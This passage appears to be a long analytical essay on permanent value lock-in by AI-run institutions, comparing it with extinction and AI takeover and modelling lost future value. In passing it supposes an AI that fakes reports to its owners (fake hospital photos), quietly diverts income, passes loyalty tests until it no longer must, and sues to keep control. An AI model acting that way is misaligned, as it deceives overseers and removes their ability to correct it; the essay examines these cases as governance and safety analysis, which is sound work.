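If nothing less worked, the institution could assign one AI to watch each person all day. In 2022, renting eight chips that together performed about as many calculations per second as a human brain cost about $10 an hour. Watching eight billion people would therefore have cost around $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times world output. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At the slow end, the annual cost would fall to about $19 trillion after twenty years, and at the fast end to about $2 trillion after ten. A much richer economy run by AI could afford either. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think far less surveillance would probably be enough. Their main doubt is about hacking, since a single attack might do more damage in a centralised world than in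 a divided one.

### How confident the authors are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider their arguments about storing goals and suppressing rivals solid. They are less certain that an institution can give AI systems its own goals and keep those goals from drifting. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't show that they have found every source of drift.

They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because an institution could manage that by stagnating. Trillions of years would require space travel and some luck with unforeseeable physical events. Leaving aside the chance of meeting aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for that long, and they say their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. These estimates are about whether such stability is possible, so the chance that it will happen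 must be lower.

Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, has also been cautious about lock-in, though he takes the idea seriously. He wrote a post about it called *Weak point in “most important century”*, and described his earlier treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

### Immortal leaders and designed successors

MacAskill also describes several ways to keep a goal in place that don't require an AI to guard a constitution. He imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s and made every member of the Politburo, the police and the army a copy of himself. But as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention when they discuss brain emulations, people's goals are partly about themselves, so each copy would care about its own happiness and could come into conflict with the others. Each copy of Stalin would also want to be in charge,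 so AI systems that cared only about the institution would probably be safer for it.

Rulers could also choose what their successors want. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems, whose preferences somebody will design, and thinks that parents may eventually be able to design their children's preferences too. A dictator could then rule a population that sincerely loved him, so he wouldn't need to spy on anyone.

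The same technology is also dangerous in free societies. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances mainly because older scientists die and a new generation grows up with better ideas. If morality advances in the same way, parents who used the technology to give their children the values they thought were right would also pass on their mistakes, and no rebellious generation would grow up to notice them.

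Finally, people might edit their own minds. A religious zealot could make himself unable to doubt, and a party member might do the same to prove her loyalty. If such people also lived forever and held power, their views would be locked in even without an institution to enforce them.

### Star systems that are easier to defend than to take

An institution might not have to rule everyone to fix its goals permanently if nobody could take away what it had. Strategists call a situation *defence-dominant* when holding territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it. Castles and trenches made war defence-dominant until people invented better ways to attack. MacAskill suggests that in space the defender's advantage might be permanent. In that case, whoever first received each star system could keep it indefinitely, and the first allocation would largely determine who controlled what from then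 on.

The best analysis of this concerns wars between galaxies. Wiblin describes the work of the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who considered how a civilisation in the Andromeda galaxy could attack one in ours, 2.5 million light years away, if both had every technology that known physics allows. The attackers could combine the light of a whole galaxy's stars into a laser that, on Wiblin's figures, would blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. But they would see their targets where they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could hit stars and planets, whose movements are predictable, but would almost always miss a habitat that changed its orbit at random.

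Attackers could instead launch self-steering projectiles at 90% of the speed of light. The defenders might then have up to 250,000 years of warning, and they would only have to push each projectile slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching it. An invasion fleet would do even worse, because it would have to slow down for thousands of years with its exhaust pointing at the defenders.

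Millidge concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. This holds only for defenders who have spread out and prepared. Humanity today lives on one planet with a predictable orbit and would be an easy target.

The defenders' advantage also comes from distance, and neighbouring stars are only a few light years apart. An attacker's information would be only about a decade old, and a defender would have far less time to react than in a war between galaxies. Defence-dominance is therefore much better supported between galaxies than between star systems. But MacAskill's argument requires it between star systems if several powers are to share the Milky Way permanently. If attack is easier at short range, the powers might fight until one held the whole galaxy, and that winner would be very hard to dislodge.

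The contest for first place could start soon. MacAskill notes that the Sun gives off enough energy in a few minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. In a November 2026 Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss how SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether it could use this lead to lock its rivals out of space. They also ask whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to do this but not to use it.

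### Lock-in escape velocity

An institution could fix its goals permanently even if none of this technology were ready when it first took power. In what MacAskill calls *lock-in escape velocity*, a world government that was safe for only ten years could use that time to develop the surveillance and loyal AI that would protect it for the next twenty.

If the chance of losing power in period n is hₙ, the chance of still being in power after N periods is

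(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_N)

This product stays above zero for ever only if the risks fall fast enough to add up to a finite total, as 10% + 5% + 2.5% and so on add up to 20%.

| Risk of losing power in each period | In power after 20 periods | After 1,000 periods | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 12% | practically 0% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … (10% divided by n) | 69% | 47% | 0% |
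| 10%, 5%, 2.5% … until it reaches 0.1%, then constant | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … without end | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Only the institution in the last row has reached escape velocity. The one above it looks almost as safe for the first twenty periods, but a small risk that it can't remove, such as a hacking method nobody has thought of, eventually brings it down. Because one danger that never goes away is enough to prevent permanent lock-in, anyone who argues that lock-in would be permanent has to rule out all such dangers, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say they cannot do.

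Lasting "for ever" is a stricter test than most people should care about, though. If the periods last 10, 20, 40 years and so on, the first twenty cover about ten million years. Even rulers with a constant 10% risk of losing power in each period would have a 12% chance of lasting that long.

In the last row, more than three quarters of the total risk falls in the first two periods. Opponents of such a government would have by far their best chance in its first thirty years, when it might still look like any other government. MacAskill thinks the process could even start before anyone has AGI. The founders of the United States had no means of fixing their values permanently, but those values have survived for more than two centuries. If the United States became the leading power after AGI and built its AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders would have influenced the whole future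 without planning to.

### If AI can't be aligned

The argument assumes that people can build AI that reliably pursues the goals they give it. Nobody knows how to do this yet for very capable systems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept this, but point out that if people kept building more capable AI without solving the problem, the likely result would be AI takeover, not a return to ordinary politics.

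*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues instead that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Autonomous AI systems can cross borders and break the law, and secret police can't threaten them or make them confess. Automation would also leave these states with many unemployed and angry citizens. These are good reasons to expect trouble for a dictator who can't control the AI he relies on, but they are much weaker once he can, since unemployed citizens are dangerous mainly when soldiers sympathise with them.

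Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also argue that lock-in needs only an easy version of alignment. Human-level AI would be enough, and its goals could be slightly wrong. It could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could forbid everyone else to use anything better. But an institution can impose such a ban only once it is dominant. While it is still competing for power, it has to use AI that is as good as its rivals', and a company or state that insisted on slow, thoroughly tested systems might lose. The institutions most likely to win may therefore be those that took the most risks with alignment.

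### Hanson's reply to MacAskill

MacAskill first argued to a wide audience that values could be locked in in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Robin Hanson responded the day it came out, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He objects that being immortal doesn't make anyone's values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can in principle live for ever, and their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, yet it "consistently rots". Immortality also doesn't let anyone take over the world, since many immortals could go on competing with one another. Hanson thinks MacAskill's scenario requires a single AI to become more capable than everyone else combined very quickly, which he considers unlikely. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

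The examples are weaker than they look. Cities and firms change because new people join them, and software rots mostly because programmers keep altering it or because the machines and programs around it change. An untouched copy of a program from 1990 has not changed, though it may be useless by now. The strongest part of Hanson's objection is that an institution has to adapt to survive, and adapting may change its goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's paper, which came out two months after his review, addresses this with resets, supervision and, as a last resort, stagnation. Only a dominant institution could stagnate and survive, so the objection still has force if several powers are competing.

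If many immortal institutions with different goals fought each other, natural selection might take over, as a reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suspected. But accurate copying would leave it few new variants to work on. The contest could end with one of the original institutions in control, or with a permanent balance of power among several.

Hanson also worries about MacAskill's proposed remedy, the *long reflection*, in which humanity would delay irreversible decisions and spend perhaps centuries working out what is good. Some authority would have to stop countries from racing ahead during this period. Hanson says that an authority strong enough to do this could impose its own values permanently, and that MacAskill doesn't consider the danger. Hanson expects values to converge much faster under central bodies that regulate competition than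 under competition itself.

The book at least partly acknowledges this dilemma. In a passage Hanson quotes, MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in later. Hanson's preferred alternative, unrestricted competition, might itself produce a dominant institution.

### Whether reflection would bring values together

If everyone who thought long enough arrived at the same values, it would matter much less who gained control. This could happen if *moral realism* is true, meaning that there are facts about right and wrong that anyone could discover. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman take this possibility seriously, and it would make their claim that many different goals can be made permanent false for any institution that kept doing philosophy.

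Even if institutions that examined their goals would converge, this would mostly help the institutions that were least dangerous to begin with, because a misaligned institution has a strong motive to refuse. The shipping company's directors, for example, have nothing to gain from asking whether ships matter. MacAskill adds that a dictator never has to hear an opposing view, whereas people in open societies have to justify themselves to critics.

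### From possible to likely

Rulers have very often tried to hold on to power, and AGI could strengthen their motive. Rulers who expected to live for thousands of years would have more to lose. If AI compressed a century of inventions and power struggles into a few years, they might also need much stronger institutions just to survive the next few decades. Once they had surveillance and loyal AI, making their rule even more stable might take few extra resources.

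Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman see disagreement between powerful groups as a bigger obstacle to lock-in than cost. AI might help overcome this disagreement. Two countries that distrusted each other could jointly design and inspect an AI to enforce a treaty, and give it control of enough weapons to make both comply. Lock-in could therefore happen through agreement as well as conquest, and an agreement would probably reflect a wider range of interests.

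They also argue that if there is a fixed chance each year that the world enters a state it never leaves, it will eventually enter one. With a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year, this would probably happen within 7,000 years. This is a good reason to expect lock-in of some kind, but not to expect a bad one, since the stable state might be a democracy that had made dictatorship impossible.

MacAskill thinks there is more than a 1 in 3 chance that an *intelligence explosion*, a period of extremely fast progress driven by AI that improves AI, begins within ten years. He also expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Both estimates are personal judgements, and the second covers every kind of lasting influence, including good constitutions and fair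 divisions of space. The chance that a misaligned institution becomes permanent must be smaller, and neither MacAskill nor Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimate it.

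## How this differs from human extinction and from takeover by AI

If the shipping company fixed its goals permanently, people would survive and its AI would stay obedient, so this would be neither human extinction nor AI takeover, the two catastrophes that researchers discuss most. Existing classifications of catastrophe can include this case, but its category depends on the criteria each classification uses.

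### Four classifications

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom sorts catastrophes into four types. In *human extinction*, people die out before they reach technological maturity. In *permanent stagnation*, they survive but never reach it. In *flawed realisation*, they reach it in a bad way that can't be fixed, and in *subsequent ruination*, they reach it with good prospects but lose them later. The shipping company's takeover would be a flawed realisation if it happened before technological maturity and a subsequent ruination if it happened afterwards. If the company banned all new inventions to keep its AI from drifting, it would cause permanent stagnation.

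Ord sorts dystopias by who wants them. In the EA Forum summary of his scheme, none of the people living in an *undesired* dystopia want it, some want an *enforced* one, and most want a *desired* one. Companies trapped in a race that everyone hates would create an undesired dystopia. The regime in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is an enforced one, and a world that contentedly followed a mistaken religion for ever would be a desired one. The shipping company's world is probably an enforced dystopia, though it needs little force because the directors want ships and most other people are comfortable. If the company designed citizens who loved freighters, its world would become a desired dystopia but would be no better.

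The other two classifications concern causes. *Agential Risks* (2016), by the philosopher Émile Torres, examines agents who could cause an existential catastrophe, on purpose or by mistake, if they had a powerful enough technology. Much of Torres's work is about people who would destroy the world if they could, such as apocalyptic sects or those who think the planet would be better off without us. But an institution can waste most of the future even if nobody in it wants to destroy anything. The shipping company's directors, for example, would be horrified by the idea of destroying the world.

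Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that people usually blame harm from AI on either misuse or accidents, and so look only at the last step in a chain of causes. They added *structural risks*, in which AI changes a situation so that sensible people make dangerous decisions. For example, if AI could locate missile submarines, a nuclear power might doubt that it could retaliate after an attack and so fire first in a crisis, even though nobody had misused the AI and it had worked perfectly.

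The shipping company's rise is largely a structural risk, since cheap and loyal AI workers removed the limits on its growth. But once the company is dominant, the risk becomes agential, because its board could vote to stop the freighters.

### The three outcomes compared

| | Human extinction | AI takeover | Institutional domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls resources? | Nobody, unless another species or aliens arrive | AI systems with goals of their own | An organisation that follows its leaders' or founders' goals |
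| Do people survive? | No | Perhaps | Usually, and perhaps in comfort |
| Does anyone intend the outcome? | Rarely | The AI systems may, but people don't | Leaders often intend to take control, but seldom to waste the future |
| How visible is the turning point? | Usually obvious | Possibly hidden until resistance is useless | Possibly hidden, because it may look like a merger, an election or a treaty |
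| What could reverse it? | Nothing that people could do | People regaining control early, or a change in the AI systems' goals | Rivals or rebels early on, and later a change of mind at the top |

The categories sometimes overlap. A state could cause extinction by fighting a war for world domination, and AI systems that took over could kill everyone.

Survival preserves humanity's potential only if the survivors can eventually change their situation. The main advantage of institutional domination over extinction or AI takeover is that people may still be in charge, and people can change their minds. The technologies in the last section would remove much of this advantage.

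### Who would replace us

Human extinction may differ less from the other two outcomes than it seems to, because it might mostly change who lives in our part of the universe rather than leave it empty. In the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates a more than 50% chance that, if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would develop advanced technology in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Even if that never happened, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50%.

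If both chances are exactly 50%, the chance that nobody replaces us is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If our replacements would do as well as we would, preventing extinction is worth only a quarter of what it would be worth if nobody could replace us. MacAskill likewise suggests that it might be 75% less valuable. If the replacements would achieve only half as much as we would, preventing extinction keeps about 63% of its value. If the catastrophe killed all life on Earth, only aliens could replace us.

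The estimate for another species is better supported than the one for aliens. Human-level intelligence has evolved only once in about four billion years, which suggests it is hard to reach. But evolution wouldn't have to start again from bacteria. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only about six or seven million years ago, and chimpanzees, elephants and other large-brained mammals might survive human extinction. We have no examples of aliens. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life Is Rare* (2021), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Anders Sandberg and colleagues argued that intelligence would typically take much longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable.

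A dominant institution would prevent this kind of recovery. No new species could build a civilisation on a planet that the shipping company's robots were already mining, and aliens would find the nearby stars occupied and perhaps well defended. In this one respect, recovery might be easier after human extinction than under institutional domination.

MacAskill makes a similar point about AI takeover. AI systems that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own, so anyone who thinks takeover is bad for the long-term future must think their civilisation would be worse than ours. MacAskill suspects most readers do think so. But he sees no good reason to make that comparison and yet refuse to ask whether a world dominated by the United States would be better or worse than one dominated by China.

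One possible reason is that all futures run by people might resemble each other far more than they resemble one run by AI. MacAskill replies that futures run by people probably also differ dramatically in value. The shipping company, with its human directors, is an example.

### Companies as slow AI

Some writers reject the distinction between AI and institutions altogether. They think we already live with misaligned superintelligences, which we call companies.

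The blog post *The UFAI among us* (UFAI is short for "unfriendly AI") describes a company as an artificial intelligence with people as its components. Its example is Joe, who works for Apple and wants more money. If Joe had simply imposed his wishes on Apple, the company would try to make money for him. Instead it tries to make money for itself, as if it had copied his selfishness and put itself in his place. One reader objected that making money for Apple is a roundabout way of making money for its shareholders, who are people.

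Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* compares companies with an imagined AI that is rewarded by people pressing a button when it answers correctly. The AI is helpful until it is powerful enough to kill everyone and press the button itself. Similarly, companies long profited by selling people better products, but may now be powerful enough to reshape the world to suit themselves.

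The best-known version is *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk the science fiction writer Charles Stross gave at a hackers' conference in December 2017. He called companies "very old, very slow" AIs and compared them to the *paperclip maximiser*, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because it has no other goal. A company's stated aim may be to make cars or beer, but it also needs revenue, or it will go bankrupt or a bigger company will buy it. It usually earns revenue by selling its product, but sometimes it changes its surroundings instead, as when car makers pay lobbyists to get laws that favour driving. Stross treats car makers, oil companies, road builders and insurers as one system, and blames it for about one and a quarter million deaths a year.

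Stross also says that the typical life span of a company in America's S&P 500 index fell from 60 years in the 1950s to under 20, which is shorter than a superintelligence trying to survive would be expected to last.

According to Boing Boing (2017), Stross thinks technology billionaires fear AI because they are projecting their fears about their own companies onto computers. Another science fiction writer, Ted Chiang, made the same argument that month. Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agreed that both companies and future AI systems pursue narrow goals while ignoring most of what people value. For example, Facebook's staff know that people enjoy seeing friends in person, but the company has little incentive to act on this. But the resemblance doesn't make AI safe, just as the resemblance fusion power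 plants would have to stars doesn't make them impossible. Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was using AI to criticise capitalism.

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that a company can do much better than any individual at work it can divide up. Boeing, for example, designs better airliners than any single engineer could. But if Microsoft had wanted to win at the board game Go in 2010, thousands of extra staff would hardly have helped, because it could only have played at about the level of its best player. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on moves over the internet. The article argues that company strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and that this is why employees can often see that their company is making a mistake.

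Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence: one that thinks faster than people, one that combines many minds, and one whose individual minds are better than human minds. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* concludes that companies come close only to the second. They can't think faster than their staff, and the blogger Benkard adds that slow communication between staff severely limits them.

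Companies also employ people with consciences. Tobacco companies behaved terribly, but their employees would still have refused to help kill everyone. Companies also don't pursue their goals consistently. For example, an executive who had a rival company's boss murdered would risk prison, while the shareholders would receive much of the benefit.

Finally, the law can close an organisation down. A 1998 settlement with American states forced the big cigarette makers to disband the Tobacco Institute, their lobbying group. But the cigarette makers stayed in business, and courts rarely dissolve large organisations. In 2020 New York's attorney general asked a court to dissolve the National Rifle Association because its leaders had misused its money, but in 2022 the judge ruled this out as too drastic.

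These replies show that today's companies are much less dangerous than a misaligned superintelligence would be. But most of the replies depend on companies having human staff, and would fail for a company run by copies of one AI. The law would still apply to such a company, as long as some state was stronger than it. So Stross's comparison exaggerates what companies are like now, but it could become accurate once they automate.

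The comparison also extends beyond companies. Readers of *The UFAI among us* asked whether governments and religions should count too, and one suggested that the term "UFAI" would be meaningless if it covered every human group, including the Egyptians who built the pyramids. Governments are arguably the most important case, because no court can forcibly dissolve a sovereign state.

### Whether companies show that AI is safe

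In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson takes roughly the view that companies are superintelligences and haven't destroyed the world, so perhaps AI won't either. He says most AI comes from large organisations, which he calls "superintelligent" because they can do far more than any individual. In his account, competitors and the law keep these organisations in check, and they test their AI systems carefully because they and their customers suffer when the systems fail. He expects the worst failures to resemble a military coup, or managers stealing from a company's owners, which are bad but don't usually threaten the rest of the world.

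He doesn't think this safety depends on kindness. Working adults could kill all retirees and take their savings, but they would have to fear that another group would do the same to them next. He expects similar fears, along with legal penalties, to restrain AI systems.

This argument is fairly strong while many groups have similar power, but much weaker for a dominant institution, which has no rivals left to fear. Unlike a coup in a small country, which may not affect its neighbours, a coup in a state with most of the world's weapons would affect everyone. Hanson also accepts that patience, higher productivity or better protection from theft could gradually enrich AI systems at the expense of humans, just as patience could enrich an institution.

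Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, tests the argument that AI is an existential danger by applying it to companies. The argument is roughly that advanced AI systems will have goals, that these goals will probably be bad for people, and that such capable systems will therefore take control of the future. Companies also have goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals that people have, and they are far more capable than any individual. The argument seems to work about as well for companies, but hardly anyone thinks they will wipe us out.

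Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but she thinks the argument for it is missing a step. Companies may be harmless only because they consist of people, or because they aren't clever or consistent enough. If so, people who make the argument should say this and show that AI will be different.

Another response is to accept that companies may be unlikely to kill everyone, but to argue that some could still take control of most resources once they no longer depend on people. That no company has done this so far is weak evidence against it, because every company so far has had human staff and been subject to a state. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies to Grace that the greatest risks should come from the most powerful organisations, which are governments such as those of the United States and China. Governments also have a more worrying record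 than companies, since they built the nuclear weapons that could destroy civilisation.

Grace also imagines AI systems that try to maximise Amazon's market share while broadly obeying the law. In her scenario, people buy huge amounts from Amazon and often wonder whether they buy too much, but killing everyone is never the best way to increase sales. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI with a silly goal would cause extinction. But if Amazon's share of the economy kept growing, the result would closely resemble the shipping company's world.

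### Whose goals govern

When AI does most of the work in every organisation, it may be hard to tell institutional domination from AI takeover. A useful test is to ask whose change of mind would change how the resources are used, regardless of who makes the daily decisions or whose name is on the documents.

A state whose army, police and tax office all run on obedient AI still pursues its ruler's goals, however clever the AI is. If the ruler decided to stop arresting critics, the arrests would stop. MacAskill expects people who seize absolute power to be more sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative and psychopathic than average, so they may be more likely to do something terrible with it.

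The same reasoning applies to a company that AI runs for human owners. If the company would build hospitals when the owners ordered it to, their goals still determine what it does, even if they haven't given an order in years. But if the AI responded to that order by sending them fake photographs of hospitals while it kept building freighters, the AI would be in control.

Partial control is also possible. Economists use the term *agency rents* for what an agent can take for itself because its employer can't see exactly what it is doing. An AI that diverted 2% of a company's income to its own projects would leave the owners in control of the other 98%. According to Hanson, economic research so far doesn't support the fear that these rents would grow as AI became more intelligent than its owners.

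Other companies have owners in name only. An example is a company owned by the foundation described earlier, whose trustees have handed their work to an AI they can no longer overrule. Changing their minds would make no difference, so we also have to ask where the AI's goals came from. If the AI does what the founder meant, perhaps centuries after the founder's death, this would be institutional domination with aligned AI. If it pursues goals that nobody chose, this is a small AI takeover, and it would become a global one if the foundation came to own nearly everything.

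An AI takeover of this kind might not break any laws. *Superintelligence and Law* predicts that AI agents will use contracts and courts to cooperate and compete with others. An AI in charge of a foundation could therefore defend its position by suing anyone who interfered.

The hardest cases are those in which nobody is in charge. In 2023 the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell classified large-scale risks from AI by who would be responsible, and included harms for which no single person or organisation would be to blame. In one of their scenarios, companies automate their management and then trade mostly with each other, much like the robot and steel companies in *Ascended Economy?*. They produce things too quickly for governments to regulate, and gradually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and even oxygen.

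If one of these companies changed its mind, the others would take its business and carry on. Only a joint decision would change the outcome, so no single institution's goals determine it. The result is an undesired dystopia in Ord's sense, and possibly extinction. It would count as institutional domination only if the companies formed a stable alliance that made decisions as a unit.

People may not be able to run the test safely. The owners can only find out whether their AI would obey an unwelcome order by giving it one. As with the loyalty tests in the last section, a disloyal AI might obey until it no longer had to.

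### Why aligned AI doesn't remove the danger

The distinction matters most for AI safety research, because making AI do what its owner wants would prevent AI takeover but not institutional domination. The shipping company's AI would pass any test of whether a system follows its operator's intentions. To detect the danger, testers would also have to ask what the operator wants and who can overrule it.

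The two dangers can even call for opposite qualities in an AI. To prevent AI takeover, we would want systems that follow orders and accept correction. To prevent institutional domination, we might want systems that sometimes refuse orders, as the KGB unit did in 1991 when told to storm the Russian parliament building. But an AI that refuses an order because the order is wrong can look much like one that refuses because it has its own goals. Letting AI refuse only illegal orders would reduce this conflict, but it wouldn't help against an institution that writes the laws.

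The warning signs are different too. Evidence of a coming AI takeover might be hidden in computations that nobody can read, while an institution's growing power would often appear in share registers, government budgets and constitutional changes, which anyone in an open society can read. But people who noticed an institution gaining power might find it harder to do anything about it. AI systems that seized power would have few human supporters, whereas the shipping company sends everyone a yearly payment that most people would probably like to keep.

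## How much value would be lost

People in the shipping company's world are comfortable, so the company's rule is a disaster only if the resources it wastes would otherwise have done a great deal of good. The amount of good they would have done depends partly on facts, such as the company's share of resources, and partly on moral views that people disagree about. A simple model helps to separate the facts from the moral views.

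### Shares and uses

Give every group that controls resources two numbers: its share of the total, s, and the value it creates with each unit, v. The value of the future is then

V = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₙvₙ

The best possible use of a unit of resources has a value of 1. A use that does neither good nor harm has a value of 0, as does human extinction, and a harmful use has a negative value.

Suppose the company controls 90% of resources. Its annual payments do some good and its freighters do none, so each unit is worth 0.05. Everyone else holds the other 10% and uses it well, at 0.8. The future is then worth

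0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.125

Almost two thirds of this value comes from the tenth of resources that the company doesn't control. If other people had controlled all the resources and used them as well as they use that tenth, the future would have been worth 0.8. The company's rise therefore reduces the future's value by 0.675, or 84% of what people could have expected. On Greaves's test, that is an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold but not at 90%.

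More generally, an institution with a share s costs the future

s × (w − v)

where w is the value other people would have created with each unit. It is easy to take a high w for granted. If other people would have achieved only 0.1 per unit, the future would be worth 0.1 without the company and 0.055 with it. The company then costs 0.045, a fifteenth as much as before, although it behaves in exactly the same way.

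An institution can also use its resources in ways that do harm, which is worse than wasting them. If the company ran its freighters with artificial minds that suffered, each unit of its resources might have a value of −0.2. The total would be 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 0.8, or −0.10. By this measure, the world would be worse than an empty one, however comfortable its human inhabitants were.

### When a small share is enough

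The model assumes that twice the resources can do twice the good. Philosophers call such a moral view *linear*. It is the most common kind of *unbounded* view, on which there is no limit to how good the world could be. Many people would disagree, and might say that a hundred billion flourishing people is about as good as things can get and that filling another galaxy would add very little. This is a *bounded* view, on which there is a limit to how good the world could be.

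Suppose that a tenth of all resources, used as well as possible, achieves 80% of the maximum. One curve that fits is

B(x) = 1 − e^(−16.1x)

where x is the total from the model above. The company's world has an x of 0.125, which gives 0.87. Without the company, x would be 0.8 and the result almost exactly 1. So the company can waste most of the world's resources and cost the future only about 13% of its value.

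The result is very different if the company does harm, and it then depends on how the view combines good and bad things.

| Moral view | Company wastes resources | Company does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.125 | −0.10 |
| Bounded, subtracting harms from goods before applying the limit | 0.87 | −0.80 |
| Bounded, with separate limits for goods and harms | 0.87 | −0.22 |
| Bounded for goods, with no limit for harms | 0.87 | −2.2 |

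In the bounded rows, the first unit of harm has as much weight as the first unit of good. If value has a ceiling that a small amount of good nearly reaches, wasting the remaining resources matters fairly little, but a small amount of cruelty can still ruin the world.

### Why most moral views may be hard to satisfy

On some bounded views, misaligned institutions matter much less, provided the institutions leave other people a modest share of resources and do no harm. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that few plausible views are *easygoing*, meaning that they count a wide range of futures as nearly the best. They call views that count only a narrow range *fussy*.

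They give extinction a value of 0 and the *best feasible future* a value of 1, where the best feasible future is roughly what humanity would achieve if things went better than in 99.99% of possible cases. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. Their main test case is a *common-sense utopia*, in which a hundred billion people at a time live happy, free lives in and around a restored natural world. Hardly anyone would give up that future for the coin toss, so most people's intuitions are easygoing, in that they value it at more than 0.5.

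On linear views, value is proportional to the resources put to good use, so a future can easily miss most of the possible value because the universe is so large. Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. A civilisation would also have to use its resources in almost exactly the right way, because the best uses are probably far better than nearly all others. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) cites a survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about how well a galaxy could be used, but it suggests that value can be very unevenly spread.

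Many bounded views are fussy too. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range the curve is almost a straight line, so the view is linear in practice. To avoid this, a bounded view must have a low ceiling that applies only to the difference humanity makes.

Even then, if a view sets separate limits for goods and harms, a tiny share of harm can lose most of the possible value. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star gets more than halfway to the limit for goods. By symmetry, one star's worth of misery gets more than halfway to the limit for harms. Humanity could settle all 10²² stars within reach, do well at every star but one, and still lose more than half of the possible value.

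A view that subtracts harms from goods first is easygoing, but it has a strange consequence. If a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by other galaxies of happiness, the total would be no better than extinction, yet adding one small utopia around a single star would make that universe nearly perfect.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that an easygoing view is unlikely to be right. Their objections to bounded views are good, but linear views have consequences at least as hard to accept. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse concedes that easygoing views are "not totally doomed". He also warns against assuming that a future with a tiny fraction of the possible value would be barren. Such a future might be like our own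 world with all the pain removed.

Someone who is unsure which view is right could average them. Suppose they give equal weight to each of three views: a linear view that values the common-sense utopia at 0.0001, and two bounded views that value it at 0.8. The average is about 0.53, which makes the utopia mostly great. But this method assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three views. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within our reach was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery should have cut the influence of linear views on decisions about familiar things by a factor of a billion, which seems absurd. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour methods that give linear views more influence over how good futures are valued, though they admit that such comparisons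 are very difficult. On those methods, both the utopia and the shipping company's world look much worse.

### Value as a product of factors

MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a more intuitive reason why a pleasant future could be worth so little. The value of the future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so a very low score on one would make the total low even if the others were high. A galaxy of happy, free but identical clones might be an example. Six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02.

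In the simplest version, there are N independent factors, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The expected value of the future is then

(1/2)^N

With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, where 1 is the best possible. The median future is worth less than 0.01, and even one better than three quarters of the others is worth 0.034. An institution is dangerous in this model because it can hold one factor near zero everywhere it rules. For example, a shipping company could allow perfect freedom and good health but lose nearly all the possible value by wrongly deciding that artificial minds don't matter.

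*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can never give a future a value below that of extinction, though a society that spread suffering wildlife across the universe might well be worse. The post adds that with hundreds of factors, the expected value could be around 10⁻²⁰ of the best possible future, which would make improving the future astronomically more important than preventing extinction.

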